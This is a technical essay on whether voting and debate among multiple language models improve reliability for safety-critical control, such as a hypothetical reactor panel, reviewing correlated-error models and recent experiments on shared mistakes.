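Safety engineers often use a cruder model that needs only one extra number. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that hit all the channels together because of a common cause. (A channel is one of the redundant units, here one model.) The remaining failures are independent. For a 2oo3 system this gives, to a good approximation,

P(2oo3 wrong) ≈ βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² − 2[(1 − β)p]³

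With p = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the common part is 0.01 and the independent part about 0.0047, for a total of about 0.015, twice the figure under independence. In the reactor, the common part could be a misleading thermometer reading that causes all three models to err in 1 per cent of cases.

Because of the first term, voting cannot reduce the error rate by more than a factor of 1/β, however good the rest of the system is. For β = 0.2, that limit is five. Littlewood cites data on hardware systems with β between 0.07 and 0.4, which would cap the reduction at between roughly 14-fold and 2.5-fold. He also repeats a worked example for a 2oo3 system that may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each channel could fail up to 18 times in 1,000 demands if failures were independent, but only five times with a realistic allowance for common causes.

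Littlewood doubts, however, that β stays constant as the channels improve. Making a channel more reliable may remove its individual faults but leave the common ones. Suppose better models halve their individual errors from 0.04 to 0.02, while the misleading thermometer still accounts for 0.01, so β rises from 0.2 to 0.33. A single model's error rate drops by 40 per cent, from 0.05 to 0.03, but the panel's drops by only about a quarter, from 0.015 to 0.011. Littlewood found little hard evidence on the question. For language models, β might rise, given the earlier finding that more accurate models share more of their errors.

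A designer who knows β for last year's models therefore can't assume the same value for this year's. Unlike the Eckhardt–Lee model, the beta factor also can't represent a case that misleads only two models out of three, because it treats a common cause as affecting either all the models or none.

### Why each added model helps less

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe language-model errors with a Gaussian copula, a method for generating correlated yes-or-no events from numbers that follow a bell curve. On each case, model j receives a score

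Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

U is the same for every model and can stand for how easy the case is. The second term, ξ_j, is different for each model and independent of the others. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold, which is −1.645 for an error rate of 5 per cent. If ρ is 0, the errors are independent, and if it is 1, equally accurate models always err together.

This is the Eckhardt–Lee idea with a continuous range of difficulty in place of two levels. For p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, majority voting gives these error rates:

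| Number of models | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.0% |
| Unlimited | 1.0% |

Going from one model to three removes 2.3 percentage points of error. Two more remove about 0.65, and all the models in the world would remove only one further point. In a very large panel the individual terms average out, so the majority is wrong whenever U is low enough that more than half of all models err. Turkmen and colleagues prove that the error rate cannot fall below

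Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is less than z. Here that is Φ(−1.645 / 0.707) = Φ(−2.33), or 1 per cent. The limit holds for the best possible way of combining the answers, so a cleverer voting rule cannot get round it.

Turkmen and colleagues fitted the model to 12 language models answering true-or-false versions of medical exam questions and found an average ρ of 0.55. They estimated ρ only from pairs of models, but the fitted copula also closely matched how often larger groups were wrong together, which is some evidence that its shape is right. On a film-review classification task, the average ρ was 0.90. With p = 0.05, the limit would be 1.3 per cent at ρ = 0.55 and 4.1 per cent at ρ = 0.90, so at the higher ρ even an unlimited panel would hardly beat one model.

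The gains from real panels were small. The most accurate model was wrong on about 17 per cent of the medical questions. A panel of five, selected for the new information each model added, was wrong on 16.3 per cent, and one selected by accuracy alone was wrong on 17.0 per cent. Neither task resembles plant control, where ρ could be higher or lower.

### Deliberately different methods

The theory also contains a more hopeful result. Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same population, so that what is hard for one tends to be hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption and let each version come from a different method, with its own pattern of difficulty. For methods A and B, the formula becomes

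P(both wrong) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when cases hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then fails together less often than independent versions would.

If each of the three models in the reactor example instead has an error rate of 0.41 on a different tenth of all cases and 0.01 on the rest, each is still wrong 5 per cent of the time. The 2oo3 vote is now wrong in 0.27 per cent of cases, compared with 0.73 per cent under independence and 3.7 per cent when the hard cases coincide. The panel's error rate can therefore vary more than tenfold with the same three accuracy figures, depending on which cases each model gets wrong.

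Littlewood and colleagues call the deliberate use of different methods forced diversity. In software it has meant using different programming languages or test procedures, and Airbus used it for the A320's flight control programs. For the reactor, a designer might combine a language model that reads the alarms with a fixed program that calculates the heat balance. The language model may make arithmetic errors, and the program may miss a fault that its equations don't cover, so their hard cases plausibly differ. It is much less clear why the hard cases would differ among three general-purpose language models from different firms.

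Still, a difference in method doesn't guarantee a negative covariance, or even a small positive one. Measuring the covariance requires running all the methods on the same cases and counting the coincident failures. Later development can also undo the difference. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Tuning all three models on one library of plant faults could have the same effect, since the remaining errors would be those the library does not cover.

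The table below compares the cases. In each row, a single model is wrong about 5 per cent of the time, and the last two columns apply when all three models must agree.

| Relation between the errors | 2oo3 vote is wrong | Unanimous answer is wrong | Models fail to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model has its own hard cases | 0.27% | 0.0015% | 15% |
| Independent | 0.73% | 0.015% | 14% |
| Beta factor, β = 0.2 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 11% |
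| Common factor, ρ = 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.56% | 11% |
| Shared hard cases | 3.7% | 0.77% | 10% |

The beta-factor panel does better than the last two panels under a 2oo3 rule, but its unanimous answers are the least trustworthy. When a common cause misleads every model, none of them dissents, so requiring unanimity prevents almost none of these errors. When a case is merely hard, at least one model often gets it right, and a unanimity rule then blocks the wrong action. The best rule for a plant therefore depends on the kind of shared error as well as the amount.

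The independent row looks optimistic for language models, at least in the related task of writing code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among three programs written by language models achieved 0.43 of the improvement expected under independence. The corresponding fractions in the table are 0.55 for the common-factor panel and 0.31 for the panel with shared hard cases, but the comparison is rough because the measures are not identical.

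### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the company Lyzr, shows how far the independence formula can mislead. Its system splits office work, such as checking invoices, into small steps and uses five model calls to vote on each step, or up to 13 if the vote is contested. The paper assumes that calls with different random seeds make statistically independent errors. It calculates that an error rate of 5 per cent per call would fall to 0.11 per cent with five calls and to 3.4 errors per million with 13. The latter rate would be a 14,700-fold improvement on a single call and would meet the Six Sigma standard, a quality target from manufacturing.

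Even if the errors are independent, the paper's formula gives about 1.0 error per million for 13 calls, not 3.4, so the 3.4 appears to be the target rather than the result of the calculation. According to an appendix, the reported rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so the results table shows calculated rates rather than observed errors. Confirming so low a rate by observation would take more than a million trials without an error.

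The formula also assumes 13 calls for every step, but the system made extra calls in only about 11 per cent of steps. If four matching answers out of five are enough to stop, the system would accept four or five matching wrong answers about 30 times per million steps, nine times the target. The default threshold is even lower, at 60 per cent of the votes, so three matching answers out of five are enough, although the paper elsewhere treats a three-to-two split as contested.

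Correlation changes the result far more. The paper reports an error correlation of 0.18 for calls to the same model at varied temperatures (a setting for how random the output is) and about 0.08 for models from different families. It also gives a formula for correlated errors:

P(vote wrong) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P(vote wrong if independent) + ρp

Here ρ is the correlation between errors, which is smaller than the copula's ρ for the same panel. The copula's 0.5 in the example above corresponds to an error correlation of 0.20. Putting the paper's ρ of 0.08 into its formula gives 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. That is more than 1,000 times the headline figure, and about one-twelfth the error rate of a single call. Further calls would not help, because the second term, ρp, does not depend on the number of calls.

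The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Rearranging the formula for 13 calls gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005. The published figure seems to be one minus the quantity needed. The paper's discussion of errors acknowledges that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share.

Even the figure of 4,000 may be too low. The formula's proof assumes, much as the beta factor does, that the calls either are fully independent or all share the same outcome. The formula is therefore not a true upper limit for other kinds of correlation. For the reactor panel with shared hard cases, which has an error correlation of 0.30, the formula gives a maximum error rate of 2.0 per cent, but the actual rate is 3.7 per cent.

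## Experiments on whether different models make different mistakes

The formulas in the previous section depend on how often models fail together, which only experiments can measure. The first large experiment of this kind tested people rather than AI models.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more random inputs and checked the answers against a reference program.

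Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Algirdas Avižienis and his group at UCLA, who had pioneered this use of redundant programs, objected that the programs were small and that the students had not followed a strict enough development procedure or tested their work enough. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether separately written programs fail independently, not whether voting is worthwhile. A stricter procedure may well remove some shared faults, but any independence then comes from the procedure rather than from separate authorship, and somebody still has to measure it.

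According to Nogueira and colleagues, overlapping mistakes occur partly because programmers read an ambiguous specification the same way, choose similar designs and follow the same habits. Language models could do all of this too.

### Programs written by language models

Nogueira and colleagues repeated the test with twelve language models in place of the students. The models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, using three prompt styles. The researchers discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the rest on about 30 tests per problem. Two-thirds of these tests were boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input.

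Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. If the programs had failed independently, voting with five would have raised it to roughly 0.95. Voting with five therefore achieved 0.44 of the possible gain, about the same as the 0.43 for three.

The result depended heavily on which models were used. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs, while one pair of weak models did worse with five programs than a single program did on average. Even the most reliable pair, at 0.97, was slightly below GPT-OSS alone, at 0.98.

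The independence baseline treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, so some of the overlap in errors arises because some tests are harder than others, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. Shared errors can outvote a correct answer whatever their cause. The overlap was stronger on the boundary cases, which are the nearest equivalent to abnormal plant conditions.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on its layout. Models that fail on different test cases may therefore still make the same underlying mistake.

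### How often wrong answers match

A voter releases a wrong action only if enough models choose it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often each pair of models picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. It uses two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models on 12,032 questions and the other from 71 models on 14,042.

In the 71-model collection, where every question has four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they chose among the wrong options at random. In the 349-model collection, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline because exam writers include wrong options that tempt people.

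The reactor menu also has four actions. In the earlier example with shared hard cases, two models were both wrong in 1.7 per cent of cases. If they choose the same wrong action in 60 per cent of those cases, they agree on a wrong action in 1.0 per cent of all cases. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong actions, the figure would be 0.08 per cent, about a twelfth as much.

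Models from different developers can also give the same wrong answers. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. When both models were wrong, a plant comparing their answers would almost never have detected the error.

The study also estimated how agreement on errors varied with each factor when the others were held constant. Models from the same developer agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more in the collection of 349 models, but only 2 points more in the collection of 71. Models with the same architecture, which was recorded only for the larger collection, agreed nearly 8 points more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 5 points more in the larger collection and 13.5 points more in the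 smaller one.

Work from 2026 confirms that newer models still share errors, but it does not confirm that better models always share more of them. In the programming study, stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. Both findings can be true because the two studies measure different things. Stronger models may fail on the same case less often, but give the same wrong answer more often when they both fail.

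### Votes that gained little

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87 per cent of the failing models chose the same wrong option. This figure seems to be the share that chose the most popular wrong option. That measure gives a higher figure than comparing models in pairs, so the 87 per cent is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent above.

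The 15 models in Manrique and colleagues' study averaged 74.6 per cent, and a majority vote beat 11 of them. It lost to the other four, probably because the weaker models had as many votes as the strong ones. The study concludes that majority voting does not help, but the scores show only that it did worse than the four best models. Plant operators who know which model is best at their decisions may do better with that model alone, but if they don't know, voting protects them against having picked a poor one.

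At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. With four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. The result is therefore no evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group has knowledge that voting cannot recover.

The models also grouped by ability rather than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. This is partly because the comparison counted right answers as well as wrong ones, and two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time must agree on at least 80 per cent of the questions.

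All 15 models failed on five questions. One of these asked about a government resolution whose text was missing from the prompt, and adding more models to the vote would not have provided that text.

Setpoints are numbers, and one might hope that errors in numbers cancel when a program averages them. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models and 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee a conference drinks. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each error into three parts:

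error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c is its further average error on that question, and u is the scatter between repeated answers. Averaging several answers from one model reduces only u. The question-specific error, c, accounted for a median of 91 per cent of the variance in a model's errors. Combining 30 answers from the same model therefore reduced error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. If the answers to each question had been unbiased, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

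The same framework gives the number of independent answers that a team of N is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ was 0.91 for two answers from one model and 0.59 for answers from different models, so three answers from one model are equivalent to 1.07 independent answers, and three from different models are equivalent to 1.37. All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. If the models on a panel advising on a reactor all tended to underestimate the heat released, the median of their proposed coolant flows would be too low.

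These figures probably overstate the problem for setpoints, because the models were small, extended reasoning was switched off, and the true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. On a separate set of 15 questions about counting objects in containers, where repeated answers varied more, averaging reduced one model's error by 22 per cent, but the median reduction was still 2 per cent.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Each model read 100 excerpts from mathematics lessons and either diagnosed why the student had gone wrong or answered that the excerpt contained too little evidence. This task resembles diagnosing a fault from a set of alarms. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between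 models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the diagnoses two human experts had agreed on. The models' majority answer scored 0.57 against the experts' diagnoses, slightly below the best single model.

The experts' diagnoses are also uncertain. Before they discussed their differences, the experts' agreement score with each other was only 0.59, so the best model agreed with them about as well as they had agreed among themselves. However, the models' errors leaned towards giving a diagnosis when the evidence was too thin. The experts judged that 21 excerpts contained too little evidence for a diagnosis, but each model gave that answer for only 9 or 10. In one excerpt, the student's answer broke off before the end, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. Models on a plant panel may likewise fail to choose "not enough information" when they should, even if it is one of their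 options.

### When agreement was a good signal

Agreement is better evidence when models that are wrong tend to give different wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports large benefits in mathematics, where this is common. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote 12 candidate answers to each question. Four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B itself, then solved the question separately, and their most common answer decided which candidate to choose. The table compares the percentage of questions answered correctly using this method, choosing the most common of the 12 candidates, and having a single model score them.

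| Question set | Questions | Most common candidate | One model scores | Four-model panel | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 674 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
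| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

The panel did best on every set. Its 20-point lead on AIME is a difference of only six questions, so its 7-point lead on OlympiadBench is stronger evidence. The lead on GPQA could be chance. The panel also did at least as well as four models trained specifically to check answers, although its lead over the best of them was within the margin of error on MATH-500 and GPQA.

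Some of the benefit could come from adding better models rather than different ones. Liu therefore compared panels of different models with repeated answers from one model of matching accuracy. The mixed panels still led by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024. But Liu acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest member when members differ greatly in ability, which fits the Colombian-law result.

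The panel was also useful for deciding when not to answer. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85 per cent of the questions, and 99.5 per cent of those answers were right. Liu also compared the outputs of programs written by four models. When the outputs all matched, the programs passed further tests 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 52.9 per cent when the outputs differed.

Unanimity was much less reliable on the other subjects. Unanimous answers were right 76.9 per cent of the time on GPQA and 70.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Liu's figures imply that the panel was unanimous on about 13 per cent of the GPQA questions. Many of the unanimous errors came from a shared convention, such as giving a result in the unit that textbooks normally use. A plant panel could fail in the same way if every model mistook a gauge pressure for an absolute one.

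Liu gives a formula for the probability that all M models agree on the same wrong answer:

P(all agree on a wrong answer) = s^M × mean of (1 − p)^M

Here p is the probability that a model is right on a given question, and s is the probability that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer. In the reactor example with shared hard cases, all three models are wrong in 0.69 per cent of cases. They agree on the tempting wrong action in 0.15 per cent of all cases if s is 0.6, and in 0.50 per cent if s is 0.9.

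Math problems have many possible wrong answers, so s is usually low. A plant menu with four actions has only three wrong ones, so mistaken models will often choose the same one. A short menu makes voting practical, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence that the chosen action is right. Requiring models to agree on the diagnosis and expected effect as well would make mistaken models less likely to match.

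Liu's scores on GPQA are strangely low, since guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 40 to 49 per cent on the same benchmark for five models, all smaller than Qwen3-235B. Cut-off or unreadable answers may have lowered Liu's scores, so the reliability of unanimous answers on GPQA is less certain than on mathematics.

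Zhang and colleagues examined cases where a model's most common answer to a repeated question was wrong, and tested how much of the agreement between its answers came from a fixed preference for that answer. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from other runs, then simulated independent draws with those preferences. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78 per cent on AIME. For the five smaller models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Repeated answers from one model therefore mostly show how strongly it prefers an answer, which can be wrong.

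### Fitting models to physical systems

In the closest engineering test, 16 language models analysed a device instead of answering exam questions (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026, *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*). Each model received a short description of the device, noisy measurements of its behaviour and a simulator. Working as an agent that ran its own calculations over many steps, the model had to build a simulation of the device in the modelling language Modelica and find parameter values, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, that reproduced the measurements. Estimating how much heat a reactor gives off is a similar task.

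Four of the five devices were simulated, so the researchers knew the true values. Runs by models from different families repeatedly settled on the same wrong values. In two such cases, Frochte and Schmidt found a likely cause. The data included the device's input only at intervals, so the agents had to fill in the values in between. Joining the recorded points with straight lines did not match the input the device had actually received, and it moved the best fit close to the wrong values. Because the error came from how the agents set up the calculation, using models from different developers did not prevent it.

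The agents did not vote, so the study gives no error rate for a panel. But a voter comparing their parameter values would have treated these matching errors as confirmation. Comparing each simulation with the measurements was a better check, because 40 of 46 runs that failed on accuracy already exceeded the permitted error on the data the agent had used for fitting. When the researchers stated the permitted error in the task, the agents checked their results against it, and more runs passed.

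One faulty simulation of a battery-driven motor passed even that check. It matched the measurements almost to within the sensor noise, yet it turned 32.9 kJ of electrical energy into 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy. A power balance exposed the error, which supports the earlier suggestion to add a heat-balance program to the reactor's panel.

### Resampling, new prompts and new developers

Three of the studies compare ways of making a panel's answers less alike. In the table, higher figures are better for programming and estimation, and lower figures are better for reasoning questions.

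| What differs between the answers | Programming: share of the possible gain | Reasoning questions: error correlation | Estimation: reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the same model answers again | 0.27 | 0.68 | 1.7% |
| The prompt | 0.44 (0.41 with one prompt) | not measured | 4.6%, possibly chance |
| The model, within one family | not measured | 0.52 | not measured |
| The model, usually across developers | 0.44 | 0.47 | 6.6% |

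The programming figures are for three programs from Nogueira and colleagues, the error correlations come from Liu, and the estimation figures come from Fortuna and Bertalanič. The estimation figures have different baselines. The first compares 30 answers with one answer, the second compares five different prompts with a shared prompt, and the last compares a mixture of five similarly accurate models with teams of copies of each model.

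Changing the model helps more than changing the prompt. In the programming study, voting among programs from a single model achieved only 27 per cent of the possible gain, even though the programs could differ in both prompt and programming language. Raising the models' randomness setting changed the teams' estimation error by about 1 per cent at most. Voting is therefore likely to give little protection against errors when a designer creates three "experts" by giving one model three different roles.

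Changing the developer as well as the model adds less than one might expect. In Liu's figures, switching from repeated answers by one model to answers from another model in the same family lowers the correlation by 0.16, and switching to a different family lowers it by a further 0.05. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not tell same-family pairs from other pairs by how strongly their errors correlated. Measuring the overlap between particular models seems more useful than relying on their developers being different.

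Low overlap in errors cannot make up for poor accuracy, though. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared 4,928 mixtures of models, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, error followed the members' average accuracy almost exactly and was almost unrelated to the correlation between their errors. A plant should therefore shortlist models that are accurate enough on its own cases, then choose the combination whose members fail together least often.

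### From question sets to a plant

The rate of unanimous errors depends heavily on the questions, so published figures cannot simply be applied to a plant. In Liu's experiments, the same four models agreed on a wrong answer for 14 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions but for none of the AIME questions. Published questions may also appear in the models' training data, while a plant's operating records usually do not.

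Small tests are also weak evidence that shared errors are rare. If a panel made no unanimous errors in 305 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without such an error. A plant may not see that many serious alarms in decades, so most of the cases would have to be simulated, and the result would depend on how realistic the simulations were.

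An exam also treats all wrong answers alike. On the reactor, two actions may both be acceptable, and wrongly holding can be far more dangerous than wrongly cutting the feed. A useful test would record which action each model chose in each case and what the reactor would have done next.

Exam questions also don't change in response to the models' answers. In a plant, if the panel adds too little cooling, the next snapshot shows the temperature still rising. The models may then correct themselves, or they may repeat the mistake until the reactor trips. Testing which happens requires a plant, or a simulation of one, that responds to the panel's commands.

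## Experiments on discussion, arbitration and the meaning of disagreement

Models that answer separately cannot correct one another's mistakes, which is the main argument for letting them discuss their answers before voting. Researchers call this multi-agent debate. It usually runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the models can revise their answers in each round.

### Debate against a plain vote

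Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much of debate's benefit comes from arguing and how much from having several answers. They ran five copies of a small model on seven question sets, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the best of three formats at each length of debate. The formats differed in which answers each copy was given to read.

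| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Five rounds of debate | 71.6 | 67.6 |
| Vote on the first answers, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The plain vote scored highest with both models, and longer debates scored lower than short ones. With Qwen, the vote's whole lead came from the arithmetic set, where it scored 99 per cent and the two-round debate 76. Without that set, the two methods are level. With Llama, the vote keeps a lead of about 2 points.

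The arithmetic scores can also be used to estimate how often a group abandons a correct answer. If the debates started from first answers as good as those in the vote, at least 23 of every 100 questions went from a correct majority to a wrong result after two rounds, and at least 32 after five. These results come from small models. With a larger Qwen model, debate scored higher, but Choi and colleagues still attribute most of the gain to voting.

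They explain the result with a model in which each agent's belief is a set of counts. Suppose three models each start with 3 counts for "raise cooling", which is right, and 2 for "hold", so each answers correctly with probability 3/5. Each model then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. On average 1.8 of the three answers are right, so the expected belief in the right action becomes

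(3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3) = 0.6

Choi and colleagues prove that belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that in every round its expected next value equals its present value.

In this example, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time before the models exchange answers and 64.2 per cent after. The exchange does change the agreement between the models. The probability that all three answer "hold" rises from 6.4 to 7.8 per cent, because each has updated on the same three answers.

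The proof assumes that a wrong answer sways a model as much as a right answer does, but a real model may be able to check an argument and find the flaw. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a rival theory, in which discussion can beat voting under certain conditions, including that a correct answer is present at the start.

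Newer experiments have found small gains at best. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested groups of three Llama, Qwen or Gemma models and found that debate improved little on the initial vote but consistently increased the number of unanimous wrong answers. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a weighted vote that drew on the debate scored 54.0 per cent on the graduate science questions of GPQA, against 52.5 per cent for independent majority voting. The difference is three questions if the test used the usual 198.

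### How discussion removes dissent

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 short programs were correct. Shu ran each program on a full set of tests to find the right answer. The models first voted blind, then held three rounds of debate. Shu compared the rounds on the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict each time.

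The panel was unanimous on 39.5 per cent of these programs in the blind vote, 95.2 per cent after one round and 99.3 per cent after three. Its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in the first round. At least one model dissented on two-thirds of the panel's errors in the blind vote, but on none after three rounds.

Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other answers, unanimity still rose 80 per cent as much as in the full debate. Showing them the other models' verdicts without the reasons raised this to 91.5 per cent of the full-debate increase. Asking each model to recheck its own answer may therefore remove much of the useful disagreement, even if the models never see each other's work.

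Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its tests. Before debate, this corrected the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, and after one round of debate it changed none. Replacing a single vote can reverse a seven-member majority only when the split is four to three, and debate had removed nearly all such splits. A heat-balance program with one vote on the reactor panel would also rarely change the decision if the models had discussed it first.

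The 291 programs were easier than the full set because models more often gave unreadable answers on contested programs. Removing the model that gave most of the unreadable answers did not change the pattern.

Language models also seem to agree more readily than people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) describes an experiment in which each model started from the answer that one member of a real human group had given before discussing a logic puzzle. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the people reached full agreement 51 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the models and 96 per cent for models with extended reasoning. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that models could not recall the well-known answer, 74 per cent of the extended-reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer.

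### When each model knows something different

Discussion helps most when no single model has enough information. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, used a benchmark of 65 decision problems in which the facts given to every model favour a wrong answer. Each model also has a private clue, and only the clues together identify the right answer. If the problem concerned a reactor, one model might know the coolant's inlet temperature, another the feed analysis and a third the maintenance history. The table shows averages over 12 language models.

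| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 9% |
| Discussion in fixed turns | 27% |
| Discussion steered by programmed rules | 83% |
| Every model gets all the facts, no discussion | 70% |

The steering program checked for signs of trouble, such as early agreement without new facts. It might then prompt the model that had contributed least for a fact it had not shared, or prompt the strongest dissenter to challenge the leading answer. The scores with steering are all multiples of 1/45, while the other scores are consistent with 65 problems, so they probably come from different sets of problems. Steering's 13-point lead over giving every model all the facts is therefore uncertain. Five of the 12 models scored 88 to 95 per cent when they received all the facts.

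When all the models on a panel read the same snapshot, none has private information to share. One model can still point out something the others overlooked, but it cannot supply a reading that is missing from the snapshot.

The 9 per cent figure is a reason for caution about giving each model a different sensor and then taking a blind vote. This design protects against a false reading only if each model can choose the right action from its own data. If the decision depends on combining the readings, a program should include them all in every snapshot, which takes less time than a discussion.

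### Rules for reaching a decision

Debate studies also differ in how they combine several answers into one. Tillmann (2025) notes in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* that it is sometimes unclear whether these studies mean the same thing by "consensus" and "majority voting". The table shows how the common rules would work on the reactor panel.

| Rule | What decides | With three models |
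|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half of the votes | Two matching answers are enough |
| Supermajority | A larger share, such as more than two-thirds | Same as unanimity |
| Unanimity | Every vote | Any model can block an action |
| Approval | Each model backs every action it accepts, and the most-backed action wins | Two models can settle on an action that only one put first |
| Ranked | Each model orders the actions, and the best combined rank wins | An action that no model put first can win |
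| Judge | One model chooses among the answers | The judge can overrule a correct majority |

Approval voting could resolve the deadlock described earlier, in which the models answered "raise cooling", "cut feed" and "hold". Either of the first two actions would have worked. If the first two models each approve both, each action gets two votes, and a preset order can break the tie. However, a model that approves almost everything would weaken the check.

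*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared voting, consensus and judge rules on seven question sets, using Llama 3 models. Consensus rules, which require the agents to agree on a solution, did better on knowledge questions, while voting and judge rules did better on logic questions. Having each agent draft its own solution first improved the results, and longer discussions made them worse. A reactor decision needs both knowledge and logic, so the comparison does not show which rule would suit it best.

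Some votes in such studies are not independent. For simple voting in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), each agent sees the finished solutions in its prompt and replies with the number of the one it judges best. Kaesberg also cites earlier work in which the order of the options affected how models voted, so a voting system that presents a list should shuffle it.

### When the minority is right

A majority vote discards the dissenting answer, which is sometimes correct. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks and debated each one for two rounds. The models still split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, or 25.5 per cent. The share ranged from 14 per cent on a pronoun task to 47 per cent on common-sense questions.

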